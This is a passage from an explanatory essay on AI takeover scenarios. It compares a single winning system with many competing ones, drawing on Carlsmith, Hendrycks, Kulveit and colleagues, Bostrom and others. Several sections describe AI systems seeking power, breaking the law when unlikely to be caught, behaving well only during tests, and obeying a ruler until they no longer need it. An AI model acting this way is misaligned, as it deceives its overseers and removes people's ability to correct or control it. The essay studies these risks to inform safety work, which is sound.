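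More systems also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each system has a 95% chance of being aligned, the chance that all of 20 are aligned is only about 36%. Carlsmith expects that the more developers there are, the more likely it is that some will be overconfident or reckless. Developers who spend less on safety may also improve their systems faster, so the least careful could end up with the most powerful systems. He adds that competition doesn't always have this effect. Drug companies also gain from being first, but regulation, legal liability and the market may have kept their standards from collapsing.

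One misaligned system among nineteen aligned ones might do little harm if the others could detect and stop it. It could still kill billions of people if defence takes much longer than attack, as it might with a new disease.

People could also die in wars between systems that were not hostile to them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity might become a "civilian casualty". They accept that gambling once on a single winner might be safer if such conflict were likely to persist. Suppose wars between the 20 systems had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The chance that people were still alive and had an ally would start at 88% and fall below 10% after about 216 years. An aligned single winner, by contrast, might keep the peace permanently.

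The thought experiment may also overstate how well people would fare under a single winner, because it treats the winner as a random draw from the competitors. A contest for control could favour systems that are willing to lie, break agreements and attack first. In that case, the winner would be less likely to be aligned than the average competitor.

### Losing control without a winner

Several systems could share the world and leave people with no part in running it. Carlsmith compares people in such a world to chimpanzees today. No single person or institution rules the Earth, but chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them.

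He uses a different story about chimpanzees to explain why people might give their power away. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where the chimpanzees work for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, win elections for their clients and plan military campaigns. Some people would use them despite the risks, and those who refused would lose elections or fall behind competitors. As people came to rely on them for more, the chimpanzees would have more opportunities to seek power for themselves.

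Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Voting and shopping also give people some influence, but economies, cultures and states may be shaped more by their dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

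People earn money because employers need their work, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and businesses would increasingly produce things for AI systems to use. People could grow richer and still lose influence. If their spending doubled while the economy grew fiftyfold, their share of the economy would fall from 70% to less than 3%. Later they might be unable to afford land and energy that automated industries also used.

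Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful they can become. An ideology that killed all its followers would die with them. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from text could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and later models learned from these posts. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily imitate it.

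Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and often to extend their political rights. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had AI police and soldiers, its rulers would no longer have to worry that their forces might refuse an order or join a revolt.

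Kulveit and colleagues don't expect these three systems to keep each other in check. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising that help them replace more. Solving a problem in one system can also worsen problems in another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, nobody would need a job to live, but people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

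People may also lose the skills they need to take back control. Trivedi and colleagues describe hospitals where junior radiologists learn to read scans from an AI system's annotations, while senior ones get less practice reading without it. Both groups then miss more of the system's errors. The system learns from their approval, so its mistakes become harder to correct, even though it does the job the hospital bought it for.

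In this account, people become unnecessary before anyone treats them as a hindrance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that officials might later see human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk, and so remove people from important processes.

### Selection among AI systems

Competition could also change what the systems are like. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection applies whenever individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three conditions, because developers build different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed.

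In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught, so it will tend to earn more and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

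Ruthless systems can spread even if their advantage is small. Suppose 1% of systems are ruthless and the rest are careful, and companies copy ruthless systems 10% more often than careful ones in each generation. Ruthless systems would make up half of the total after about 48 generations, or four years if a generation lasted a month. Competition could therefore reduce the 10% share of aligned systems in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment.

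Governments at war might hand power to AI systems even if they understood the danger. Hendrycks imagines leaders who think that giving AI control of their weapons carries a 10% risk of losing control of the AI, but that they will certainly lose the war if they don't. They might accept the risk, and their enemies might do the same. He concludes that the AI systems would win such a race, rather than either government.

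However, the traits that selection favours depend on the environment, and for now people control most of it. If courts imposed heavy penalties on companies whose systems cheated, and inspectors caught enough of them, careful systems would spread faster. Hendrycks accepts that regulation and close cooperation between countries could weaken the pressure. But he points out that punishment has never eliminated cheating among people, since some behave well only when they might get caught. AI systems could likewise behave well only during tests.

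Competition can reward trustworthiness as well as ruthlessness. Human trust and friendship evolved among people who competed with one another, and AI systems might also gain from being reliable partners. But they would have a reason to be reliable only towards those who could help or hurt them, and people might not be able to do either for long.

Hendrycks proposes that cooperative AI systems unite against any system that tries to dominate, much as groups of early humans restrained would-be tyrants. He calls this alliance an AI Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a power that keeps the peace. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined. The allies might also turn on people, so he thinks they should continue to need people in some way, as coral and the algae inside it need each other. He doubts this dependence would last, because systems that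 found a way to do without people would work more efficiently.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people probably wouldn't allow what *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. He objects that in gradual scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in reality people form movements, change laws and refuse to use things. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

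People may also react long before AI can do what they fear. Jedlička compares this to a run on a bank, in which customers who wrongly believe the bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. His term "social singularity" means a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI. Such a break could stop the gradual loss of control, reverse it, or send it in a direction nobody predicted.

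This is a good objection to treating a smooth decline as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about the result. People often lose political struggles, and fear of falling behind could make governments build AI faster. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but they argue that companies and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't, and that AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they grow.

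Timing may therefore matter more than whether people object. A general strike loses much of its power once factories and armies no longer need human staff. If people wait for clear proof that they have lost influence, they may no longer be able to recover it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking warning signs, such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

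### What a good singleton could do

If competition pushes people aside, a power strong enough to end it might protect them. Bostrom gives this as one advantage of a good singleton. Such a singleton could change which traits help a system spread, so that evolution no longer led to a terrible outcome. In Hendrycks's example, it could find the AI that was secretly breaking the law and shut it down before anyone copied it.

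A singleton could also end arms races, which are expensive even if nobody fights. It could make all countries disarm together, which none can safely do alone. In space, rival powers might use up resources to claim territory before others do. Bostrom cites a model by Hanson that predicts such a race unless there is a singleton. A singleton that people set up in advance could also stop one state or person from using a technological lead to take almost everything, and could share the benefits more equally.

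All these advantages depend on the singleton being good and staying good. Bostrom admits that with a bad one, "all the eggs are in one basket". In a world of many states, a badly run country may fall behind its neighbours, who may invade it. Its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to places that do better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and surveillance might let it last forever.

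As a remedy, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton preserve a variety of societies inside itself. People could then see which arrangements worked and move between them. But the societies would survive only as long as the singleton allowed them to, so they would be a poor safeguard if its goals changed.

### What several systems could prevent

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, describes further dangers of relying on one system. A central project might fix its values permanently before anyone found out what was wrong with them. Its own testers might miss a flaw that a larger number of outsiders would have found. The prospect of controlling everything would attract ruthless people, who would compete to run the project. An accident or successful attack in one place could affect the whole world.

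History somewhat supports this view. Governments with nearly unlimited power caused some of the worst disasters of the twentieth century, while societies with several centres of power have generally treated people better. The belief that a single AI would be safer depends much more on reasoning about things that have never happened. But a world with several superintelligences has never existed either, and past societies with divided power were all made up of human beings, whose work and consent rulers needed.

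The essay acknowledges that having several systems would also be dangerous, including through the spread of AI that can help design biological weapons. If 100 groups had such AI, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5% a year. Checks and balances work well against a group that wants to rule, because the others can gradually push back, but they are much less useful against a group that can do irreversible damage in a day.

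*Multipolar AI is Underrated* proposes building safety into the technology. Its example is seL4, a small program at the core of some computer systems that gives each component access only to what it needs for its task, so a hacker who takes over one component can't easily reach the rest. Mathematical proofs show that seL4 keeps the components separate, and it has protected autonomous vehicles from attackers in a test by an American defence agency. If AI systems worked within similar limits, a flaw in one might not endanger the others. But the proofs apply to a small program that people understand well, and nobody can yet prove anything comparable about the goals of a large AI model.

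The essay also describes a possible future in which everyone has a personal AI that looks for useful deals and negotiates for its owner. People would then have many allies, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's 10% would give them an average of two out of 20. But an AI running on a phone might be little help against one with a data centre. People would also need to be sure that their AI worked for them and not for the company that made it.

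### A winner that obeys someone

A winning system might have no goals of its own and follow the orders of a person, a company or a government. Bostrom's list of outcomes that a good singleton could prevent includes a state, a small elite or an individual using superintelligence to harm everyone else or to take enormous amounts of resources. Solving the technical problem of alignment would make such misuse easier, because the system would reliably do what its owner wanted.

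In the past, nobody could seize or keep power without help. A coup needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them might refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them stay silent is less than 1%. If AI systems could replace all but ten of them, the chance that those ten stay silent would be about 90%. Real plotters choose people they trust, so their odds would be better than the first figure, but the comparison shows how much protection a country could lose if it automated its army and civil service.

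Under such a ruler, most people would be unnecessary, because machines could do their work and fight in their place. Some would also be a hindrance, since judges could rule against the ruler, engineers could alter the system, and foreign governments could build a rival. The ruler would have good reason to take away their power, but a secure ruler could do so without killing them.

People would probably be more likely to survive under a human ruler than under an AI that cared nothing for them. A human ruler needs air and food, and usually cares about at least some other people. Christiano's point that keeping everyone alive would take very little of a winner's resources is also more convincing for a human ruler, since most people would give up that little to prevent billions of deaths. Some people would still be in danger, because dictators have murdered millions they considered enemies or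 inferiors, even while they needed the rest of the population to work.

Which people the system protected would depend on who controlled it. A national government might look after its own citizens and treat foreigners as obstacles. A company might reward its owners and ignore everybody else, including the governments that used to regulate it. An elected government would have to answer to voters only while elections still decided who gave the system its orders. To preserve voters' control, developers could design the system to refuse some orders, such as an order to cancel an election. But anyone who could retrain the system without anyone else's approval could remove that restriction, so several independent institutions would need to approve any change.

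If several governments each had an obedient system, none of them could rule the whole world, and people might be able to leave a country that treated them badly. But each government would still need its own citizens less than before.

The ruler might also be mistaken about who was in charge. A system seeking power for itself could obey orders until it no longer needed the ruler's protection, leaving the ruler in the same position as everyone else. Even a loyal system could make a dictatorship last far longer than any before it. When dictators die, their successors sometimes change course, but a system that kept enforcing a dead ruler's wishes could prevent that.
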